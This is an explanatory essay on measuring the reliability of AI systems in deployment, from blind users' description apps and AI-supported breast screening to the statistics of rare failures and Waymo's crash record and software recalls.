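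People in experiments are also imperfect substitutes for real customers. Zhou and colleagues paid their participants to play customers from written instructions, and someone who has really missed a flight may be less patient. Customers also can't judge everything. Participants thought that 71% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures were successful, and that a third of those it marked as successes were failures or only partial successes. Some of the disagreement may come from the benchmark's narrow scoring rule, but a customer can also be pleased with a refund that the company's policy forbids. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions still hold.

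### Descriptions that a blind user cannot check

A sighted traveller can notice a wrong date on her ticket, but a blind person whose phone mistakes a tin of beans for soup may not find out until she opens it. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how image quality affects product descriptions, cites an earlier experiment with a prototype app that identified drinks, crisps and tinned food. The blind participants noticed only half of its errors, even after several attempts, perhaps because many of the packages felt alike.

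When a user misses some of the app's errors, it also seems more reliable to her than it is. If it misidentifies ten items in a hundred and she notices five, it seems to be right 95% of the time. Using it for longer won't correct this impression unless she later discovers the other mistakes. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reports that blind users often form mistaken ideas of how AI tools work and sometimes treat them as more reliable than they are.

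People who come to trust a system can start using it for more dangerous tasks. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) summarises a two-week diary study in which 20 blind and partially sighted people used one description app. They were generally satisfied, and as their trust grew they began using it for high-stakes tasks such as inspecting medical records. Other studies found more scepticism and dissatisfaction.

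Relying on an imperfect app can still be reasonable. *Real-Time Assistive Navigation for the Visually Impaired* (2025) summarises another two-week diary study, in which 16 people often relied on AI descriptions despite occasional mistakes. They regularly used them to identify objects and assess scenes in familiar rooms. Someone who knows her kitchen can often tell when a description is implausible, and a wrong guess about a tin does little harm. The alternative may be to wait for a sighted person or do without the information.

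Some errors come from the model, which may describe things that are not there, and others come from the photograph. A user who can't see the screen may not know that the label is blurred or outside the picture, and the model then gives a wrong answer if it guesses instead of asking for another photograph. The app's design can add to the problem, since most products don't show how confident the model is or offer alternative descriptions.

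One remedy, proposed in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), is to show blind users where different models' descriptions disagree, as a warning of possible errors. This works best when the models' error consistency is low, because models that make the same mistakes will agree on a wrong description.

In *Beyond Being Accurate*, blind people explored the parts of an image by touch instead of just hearing a caption, which made them more sceptical of the AI's errors. Scepticism helps most when users doubt only the incorrect descriptions, because a user who doubts everything also loses the benefit of the correct ones.

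Many tasks also require more than a description. *(Computer) Vision in Action*, which compares sighted helpers on a remote connection with an AI voice agent, gives the example of finding a stain on a blanket. The user has to move the blanket or the camera while the helper looks, and each must respond to the other. A benchmark of still photographs with correct captions doesn't test this cooperation. Its average score also doesn't separate errors that a user can detect by touch from those she can't. A requirement for such an app could set a stricter limit for confusing two boxes of tablets that feel identical than for confusing a box with a bottle.

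### Breast screening in Sweden

AI support still helped when the Swedish MASAI trial tested it in a working breast-screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022.

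The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. If a tenth of examinations score 10, a hundred examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The reduction in the trial was 44%.

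An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The other results come from the trial's 2026 abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces.

| Result | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
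| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found a smaller difference in detection (6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000) that narrowly missed statistical significance. The final difference is clearer, but the fall in interval cancers is still uncertain. The estimate is a 12% fall, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. This is enough to conclude that AI support was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

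The higher sensitivity needs care for the same reason. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found by screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

- With AI support: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%
- Standard reading: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = about 74%

Most of the increase in sensitivity comes from the extra 1.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, because interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, finding them raises sensitivity without helping the women. The European panel considers a benefit more likely, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI support (75 against 89), which also suggests a benefit, though none of these figures measures deaths.

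The software still missed cancers, and a high score was not a diagnosis. In Norwegian records, the version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Some of the rest may have been too small to see at the time. Radiologists also have a hard decision to make about women with the top score. If 100 women in every 1,000 score 10, more than 90 of them don't have cancer, and recalling them all would cause needless worry and further tests. In the interim analysis, radiologists using AI recalled only about 22 women per 1,000. If they decide not to investigate a cancer with a top score, it is missed even though the software flagged it.

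Several features of the programme may explain why the benefit held. Radiographers take mammograms in a standard way with dedicated equipment, so the pictures probably varied less than those in the Thai clinics. The users were specialists who could look at a marked area and disagree with the software, unlike a blind person listening to a description. The software also did only part of the work, since at least one radiologist still read every examination. MASAI did not test these explanations separately.

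The trial tested the software, the radiologists and their routine together, so its results are better evidence of how the software performs in daily use than a score for the software alone. Bean and colleagues also tested models and users together, and found that most of the models' ability was lost when people used them.

According to the European panel, two non-randomised studies reported 17% and 18% increases in detection, so the benefit is probably not confined to the Swedish programme. But the result could change with a different version of the software or a different role for radiologists. In the Norwegian records, a newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that let the software clear low-scoring examinations without a radiologist would be using an arrangement that MASAI did not test.

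## How rare must serious failures be, and how much testing can show it?

In the Swedish screening trial, fewer than two women per thousand had interval cancers, too few to determine whether AI support reduced them. The worst failures in transport are far rarer. American drivers cover roughly 92 million miles for each road death, so a driverless car could run for years before anyone discovered a fatal flaw in it.

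### Limits per hour and limits per demand

The best-known numerical limits come from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ranks failures by the severity of their effects and sets lower limits on how often the more serious ones may occur.

| Class of failure | Possible effect | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
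| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure from a target of fewer than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur only once in a billion hours. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet flies for so many hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts the chance of a particular failure of this kind occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%.

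IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs) and two ways of measuring failures. Engineers count dangerous failures per hour for a system that is constantly in control, such as software that steers a car. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, they measure the share of demands on which it fails.

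| Level | Constantly in control: failures per hour | Rarely needed: failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Because a year has 8,760 hours, the two columns roughly agree for a system that has to act once a year, but not for one that has to act often. An automatic brake that fails on one demand in 10,000 would fail about once in 10,000 years if it were needed once a year, but about once a year if it were needed every hour.

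### Why the limits are hard to apply to learned perception

Aircraft engineers calculate the billion-hour figure instead of waiting to observe it. If each of two pumps has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But two computers running the same perception model don't fail independently, because the errors come from the model and not from worn parts. If the main computer fails to recognise an overturned lorry, the backup will too.

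The FAA doesn't accept a calculation alone. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, with narrow exceptions. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, its guidance recommends that engineers define the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. Pedestrian recognition has no complete set of requirements.

An engineer also can't turn an accuracy score into an accident rate without knowing how long the errors last and how the car reacts to them. Most errors do no harm, and those that do tend to occur in several pictures in a row. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so software that is right about 99.9% of them makes 36 errors an hour. If every error were catastrophic, the aviation limit would allow only one in 36 trillion pictures.

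### The rule of three

The alternative to calculating a failure rate is to test the whole machine. Suppose it fails in a share F of independent trials. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − F)^n. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, a tester needs enough trials that a machine with a failure rate of F would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F

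The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − F) is close to −F when F is small. To show that software misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, for example, a tester needs about 3,000 pictures in a row without a miss.

In another RAND study, *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads.

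| Failure to rule out | Limit | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95% confidence from such a test means a system that isn't safe enough would have at most a 5% chance of passing, not that there is a 95% chance the cars are safe enough. Calculating that probability also requires a prior belief about how safe they are.

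The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because they assume no deaths. After one death, reaching the same confidence takes about 435 million miles, and after two it takes about 580 million. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers will often need this extra distance, because it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

### Showing that a machine is slightly better

A regulator may want to know that a machine is better than people, not just that it is no worse than a fixed limit. This takes far more driving, because the test has to distinguish two similar numbers that both vary by chance. Kalra and Paddock's formula for this amounts to:

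Miles needed ≈ 6.2 × (1 − A) ÷ (A² × H)

H is the human death rate per mile and A is the machine's advantage, so A is 0.2 for a car 20% safer. The 6.2 comes from requiring 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the advantage if it exists. The table gives the miles and the expected deaths over that distance.

| Machine's advantage | Miles needed | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with the machine |
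|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 billion | 124 | 99 |
| 10% | 51 billion | 557 | 501 |
| 5% | 215 billion | 2,350 | 2,230 |

Halving the advantage more than quadruples the distance, because A is squared. The 10% row is a problem for the argument that governments should allow cars that are 10% safer than the average driver, because the fleet of 100 cars would need about 2,300 years to prove that it had met this standard. A fleet of 10,000 would need 23 years, and the public would be sharing the roads with it during that time.

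Kalra and Paddock suggest a less demanding test that needs fewer miles. It checks only whether self-driving cars are at most a small amount worse than human drivers. If the cars are in fact 20% safer, showing that they are not 20% more dangerous takes about 2.8 billion miles, a quarter of the distance needed to show that they are safer.

These calculations treat the human death rate as known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because car design improved. Drivers also don't report every injury or crash.

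### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

Two papers from 1993 made the general case that testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates. They deal with conventional software, but the arithmetic is the same for a neural network.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

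Developers can fix each fault they find and project the improvement forward, but reaching the requirement this way can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1% after several fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

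Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two versions do. If the failures are independent, this happens on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would again take an impossible amount of testing. A car with a camera and a laser sensor has the same problem, because fog or heavy rain can impair both.

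Littlewood and Strigini approached the question through probability. If an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing, they calculate that:

Chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand without failure is therefore only 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. A good development method doesn't help much. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, a similar calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed again, which is far too low when the next product could crash an aircraft.

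Both papers show that testing alone can't demonstrate extreme reliability in advance, but not that extremely reliable systems can't exist. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the software of a SIL 4 system, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest reliability.

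The argument is weaker for modest requirements. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Showing that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, which a laboratory can often arrange. People also fail often at some of the tasks machines take over. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might already reduce the risk.

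### Simulating the dangerous moments

Most miles of driving contain nothing dangerous, so testers can shorten a test by leaving them out. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in front of a self-driving car once every 100,000 miles, and the self-driving car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases. Cut-ins would cause one crash per 100 million miles. A simulator can produce 100,000 cut-ins directly, which would otherwise take 10 billion miles of driving, and record about 100 crashes. Multiplying the crash rate per cut-in by the real frequency of cut-ins gives the number of crashes they cause per mile.

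Dangerous situations are too varied to script one by one, so researchers train programs to create them. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make risky moves when these were likely to cause a crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, would have been very slow because crashes are so rare, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data. They corrected for the extra danger by counting a crash as a thousandth of a crash if the move that caused it was 1,000 times more common than in real traffic. They reported that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that rate, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000.

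The calculation assumes that the researchers know how often each risky move happens in real traffic. If cut-ins are ten times as common as they think, they will underestimate crashes from cut-ins tenfold. It also assumes that the simulator contains every important danger and that the car reacts to simulated objects as it would to real ones, which is doubtful for perception. Feng and colleagues tested a real car on a track, but the vehicles around it were simulated, so its success is weak evidence that its cameras would have detected real ones.

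Simulation is more convincing as a way to find faults than as a way to measure how often they occur. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a learning program, able to change the simulated conditions, produced fog dense enough to disable a car's perception software, which made the car stop in the middle of a drive. A manufacturer can act on that result without knowing how common such fog is. Researchers are still working on how to search for faults. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes guiding such a program with a continuous measure of danger, so that it can learn without waiting for a crash.

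### Adding earlier evidence

A car reaches the road after years of simulation, track tests and design checks, but the rule of three does not account for this evidence. Bayesian methods include it as a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate was before the road test. Engineers rarely know enough to specify a complete prior, though, and an optimistic guess can make a dangerous car look safe.

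Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, present a version of *conservative Bayesian inference*. Engineers state only what they can justify, such as "we are 90% sure that this car is at least ten times as safe as a human driver". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result. In this example, that prior gives a 90% chance that the car is exactly ten times as safe as a human driver and a 10% chance that it is very slightly more dangerous than one.

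The table shows how many miles without a death would then be needed for a 95% probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence before the road test that the car is ten times as safe | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |
| 95% | None |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. The bottom row shows the weakness of this approach, because engineers who are already 95% sure need no road test, and the safety claim then depends entirely on whether their confidence was justified. The method guards against optimism about whatever the engineers leave unstated, but not in the 95% itself.

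Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong", though not because of dishonesty. A regulator could reasonably accept a prior based on the record of an earlier, similar car, but should be more suspicious of one based mainly on the maker's opinion of its own design.

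### Counting near-misses

Near-misses are much more common than crashes, so a carmaker can measure how often they happen in far fewer miles. It might count how often a car brakes hard or comes within a second of hitting something. One statistical method extrapolates from the smallest gaps recorded to a gap of zero, to estimate how often the car would crash.

Estimating crash rates from near-misses assumes that the two have the same causes and occur in a stable ratio. Hard braking is a sign of danger if the car usually brakes in time and occasionally doesn't. But a car that fails to see a pedestrian at all does not brake, so its record may contain no near-misses before it hits someone. Another car might brake hard for every plastic bag and record thousands of near-misses without being likely to crash. Ratios learned from human drivers may therefore be wrong for machines.

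Injuries are a closer substitute for deaths. The American figures contain about 70 reported injuries for each death, so a maker could show a low injury rate in a few million miles. But a machine might prevent many minor collisions in slow traffic and still fail to see motorcyclists on fast roads, in which case injuries would fall much more than deaths.

Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of road tests to study another substitute, the occasions when a test driver took over from one of Waymo's cars. These events are plentiful, but they partly reflect the driver's caution. If a company tells its drivers to take over sooner, takeovers become more frequent even though the car hasn't changed.

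### What an update does to past evidence

All these methods assume that the machine tested is the one people will use. Suppose a company updates its software every month and its fleet drives 5 million miles a month. After five years the fleet has driven 300 million miles, enough for the rule of three if nobody has died, but no version has driven more than 5 million. If the company restarts the count after each update, it will never get close to 275 million. To add all the miles together, it has to assume that no update made the car more dangerous.

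Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble. Confidence is harder to gain with learned software, because the side effects of a change are harder to trace. A programmer who corrects a line of ordinary code can often work out which functions depend on it, but retraining a neural network on pictures of overturned lorries may also change how it responds to cyclists.

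When a company updates its driving software, it can check how much of its earlier test evidence still applies by running the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and examining every case where they differ. If they differ in only a few harmless cases, the company can reasonably carry over most of that evidence. But recordings contain only situations the fleet has already encountered, and they don't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new version.

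### Many hazards, each of them rare

Suppose one model of car has a single flaw that kills someone every 100 million miles. Another has 1,000 different flaws, each of which kills someone every 100 billion miles. Both have the same death rate, so a test of 275 million miles can't distinguish them. Engineers can correct the first model's only flaw after one death and prevent all later deaths from it. In the second model, they might correct three flaws after three deaths in 300 million miles, but 997 would remain.

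Real software can resemble the second model. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. The common faults appear first, so each repair tends to improve reliability less than the one before. After 40 failures, another program they examined had been tested for 22 times the average time between failures it had reached by then. After 130 failures, the multiple was 70.

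No list of a car's hazards in an open environment is complete, but engineers can estimate how much of the danger is missing from it. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's is:

Share of future events that will be of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all events seen

If a fleet has recorded 500 dangerous events, and 60 of them were each the only one of their kind, about 12% of future dangerous events will be of kinds that nobody has recorded yet. This estimate assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide events into kinds. It doesn't predict how many of the new events will be fatal.

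## What does the safety record of driverless cars show?

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It also publishes data on its crashes and the human baseline it compares them with, so outsiders can check its cars more closely than almost any other machine that replaces human perception and judgement.

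Waymo (2026) announced the latest results on 24 September. The table gives crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer (55 crashes) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer (841 crashes) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer (357 crashes) |

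The results have changed little as the fleet has grown. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes at 170 million miles and a 94% reduction at 220 million. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in both releases.

### Building the human baseline

Comparing the raw number of crashes would be unfair to Waymo. For most of this period, American rules required operators of driverless cars to report any physical contact, however slight. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Few people would call the police about a bump like that, so the comparison focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

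Waymo calculates the crash rate of human drivers in the counties where it operates by dividing their crashes in police records by the miles they drive there. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and then makes two corrections.

The first adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi does 70% of its driving downtown, it should be compared with people who do the same, and they would average 4.8. Waymo makes this calculation using many small areas of each city.

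The second correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo assumes that 100 took place for every 68 in the records. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

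The crash rate also depends on whether you count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo knows only how often its own cars are in crashes, so it compares this with crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile.

Some differences remain. Nobody publishes how many miles people drive at each hour, so the baseline can't allow for the higher crash rates late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record contains little evidence about how well cameras work in frost.

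### Three serious crashes where people would have had 58

If 55 fewer serious crashes is a reduction of 94.82%, human drivers would have had about 58 (55 ÷ 0.9482) over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had three.

A count of three is small enough that luck might partly explain it. For rare, independent events, it gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average. That is 1% to 15% of the human number, 58, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

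This interval treats the baseline of 58 as exact, which it isn't. But even if 58 were twice the true figure, the least favourable end of the interval would still be a reduction of about 70%. Waymo also classifies a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the rest as unknown. If two of the unknown crashes were serious, the reduction would fall to 91%. Neither problem changes the conclusion that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same streets.

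### Why the rate of deaths is still open

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. According to the Arizona news report *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts in a comparison with human drivers, because the human death rate also includes people who die through somebody else's mistake. After one death, the mileage Kalra and Paddock require rises to about 435 million.

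Their calculation used the death rate for the whole United States. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, gives local figures. From 2021 to 2024, people in Waymo's areas drove about 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, and 4,895 of their vehicles were in fatal crashes. At that rate, about six of their vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

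Six may be too many, because these roads include fast ones, where crashes are more often fatal, while Waymo's cars spend much of their time on slow streets. The number of fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars is also uncertain, but it can't be more than three if the count of three serious crashes is complete. The table shows how often human drivers would do at least as well by luck.

| Fatal crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of one or none | Chance of three or fewer |
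|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 15% |
| 3 | 20% | 65% |

Only the top left figure would be convincing evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly, and it depends on using the higher estimate for human drivers and the lowest plausible count for Waymo.

Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many of the deaths human drivers now cause. The simulation can't show whether the cars would cause new kinds of deaths, because it included only crashes that human drivers had already had.

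### Checks by other methods

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Peer review checks the method, but the researchers still had an interest in the result.

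Teoh and colleagues have no such interest. To account for unreported crashes, they removed trivial crashes from the driverless cars' record instead of adding missing ones to the human record. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

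Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of this kind than human drivers, and 81% fewer involving injuries. The study is a preprint and relied on subjective judgements, but its injury figure almost matches Waymo's own.

The agreement is weaker in individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's latest figures show 90% fewer injury crashes, while those of Teoh and colleagues imply 76% fewer (and only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds). Most of the difference comes from the crash rates they use for human drivers. Waymo's baseline for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and used only reported crashes, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the size of the benefit, though not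 its existence, depend more on a statistical model. Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than people's, by 3%, but the cars had driven very little there at the time.

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police records. A peer-reviewed study led by the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no claims for injuries. A later study of 25 million miles, by Swiss Re and Waymo, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer brakes and other safety equipment explain little of Waymo's advantage. Claims also reflect who has to pay, so they come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do.

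### Is the average driver too easy an opponent?

Teoh and colleagues point out that a baseline of all drivers, including reckless ones, measures how people drive rather than how well they can drive. The British standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter.

Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Both points are fair, but they don't settle how its cars compare with careful drivers. In the imaginary country of 100 drivers, careful drivers crashed half as often as the average. If the same were true in Waymo's cities, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than careful drivers. Careful drivers would match Waymo only if they had less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes.

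Another objection is that a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anybody is in the car, and that crashes in which airbags opened fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer because having nobody in the car doesn't affect the airbag measure.

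Waymo's pooling of software versions is harder to defend. The company adds up miles driven by many releases and argues that separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. That is true, but a fault in one release might not show up in the total, and one release in autumn 2025 did contain a serious fault.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars could recognise such a bus and stop for it, but some then drove on while the arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that Waymo had to complete, explains why.

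The cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how they predict other road users' intentions. After the change, a car stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past to clear the way. Earlier software also made cars clear the way for priority vehicles but hadn't caused this problem, so a change to one part of the system had produced a fault in another.

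Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October after noticing that their cars were passing buses more often. NHTSA opened an investigation into one incident that month, reasoning that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

Waymo installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November and later issued a recall for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, had counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing them since August, according to Good Morning America. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it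 could ensure they would obey the law.

The repair did not end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, describes a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The district reported another incident two days later.

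The new software may well have removed the fault that Waymo found, since the car in January stopped and asked for help. But the law requires a car to stay stopped until the bus has finished, and this car failed to do so for a different reason. A recall that corrects one cause is therefore weak evidence that the car now meets the requirement.

Five human drivers also passed the bus in January, four of them before the Waymo car had received its answer. Waymo looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the figures. Waymo's cars were clearly worse than a careful driver, though without those figures nobody can tell whether they were worse than the average one.

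### Construction zones, floods and emergency crews

In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities. Its cars had driven past signs closing the ramps and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that a car might drive through such a zone at speed because it fails to recognise the zone or gives too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

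The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June to detect construction zones and avoid entering them, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Waymo's published comparison can't show whether the update worked, because it ends two weeks after the update began and leaves out freeways.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall in May over flooded roads. On higher-speed roads, the cars slowed down but did not stop when they detected water they might be unable to cross. As with the school buses, the cars recognized what mattered but made the wrong decision about it.

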